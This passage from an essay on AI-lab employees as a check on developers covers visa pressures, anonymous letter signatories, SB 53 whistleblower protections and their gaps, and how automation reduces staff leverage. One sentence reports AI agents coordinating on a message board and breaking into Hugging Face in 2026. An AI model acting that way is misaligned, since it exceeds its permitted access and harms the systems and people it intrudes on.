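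Foreign researchers on the most common American visa for skilled workers generally have only 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing or leaving a job. A senior scientist can do that easily, but a junior engineer who has just denounced an employer might struggle.

Employees can only object to what they know about. Developers keep their best methods and some of their models secret even from much of their own staff, partly for good reasons such as preventing theft. The tighter security that Amodei and others want would also leave fewer people able to notice a problem.

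Some employees seem cautious about speaking publicly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures saved on the first day, lists 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134. Nearly a quarter were therefore anonymous, even though the letter was mild and the two companies with the most signatories had endorsed it. Some may simply have wanted privacy.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the law on safety frameworks, also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The employees must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's other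 requirements. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and pass reports to directors and officers at least quarterly.

If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

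SB 53's whistleblower protection fills part of the gap described in the 2024 letter, since it covers reports of dangers that break no other law. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who found evidence of such a danger would have to rely on older laws, as would many contractors, and those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect somebody who goes to a newspaper, even after the company and the state have both ignored a report.

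The danger also has to be catastrophic, which the law defines as over 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee who wanted to report the agents' message board in May 2026 would have struggled to argue that it posed a danger on that scale. Other laws might have helped once the agents broke into Hugging Face, because hacking is illegal.

The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect both employees and contractors, including when they report a substantial and specific danger that a company has failed to address. Such laws help people who already want to speak, but they do much less for someone who keeps quiet to protect $10 million in shares or who worries that no other developer will hire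 a known whistleblower.

### When developers need fewer researchers

Employees have this leverage only while developers need them. Axios reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. In November, the company said it had met its own threshold for automated AI research.

At first, automation could give researchers more bargaining power. If each one directs AI agents that multiply the work done by five, the company loses as much work when 200 leave as it did before when 1,000 left. That advantage lasts only while the agents need skilled people to direct them. Once agents can nearly manage alone, replacing a researcher might cost $300,000 instead of $3 million. Losing the same 200 people would then cost $60 million instead of $600 million, or about eight hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Agents might object to dangerous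 work, but the company trains them and can change how they respond. Employees who hope to restrain a developer would therefore have to secure binding promises or laws while the company still needs them, which may be well before the most dangerous models arrive.
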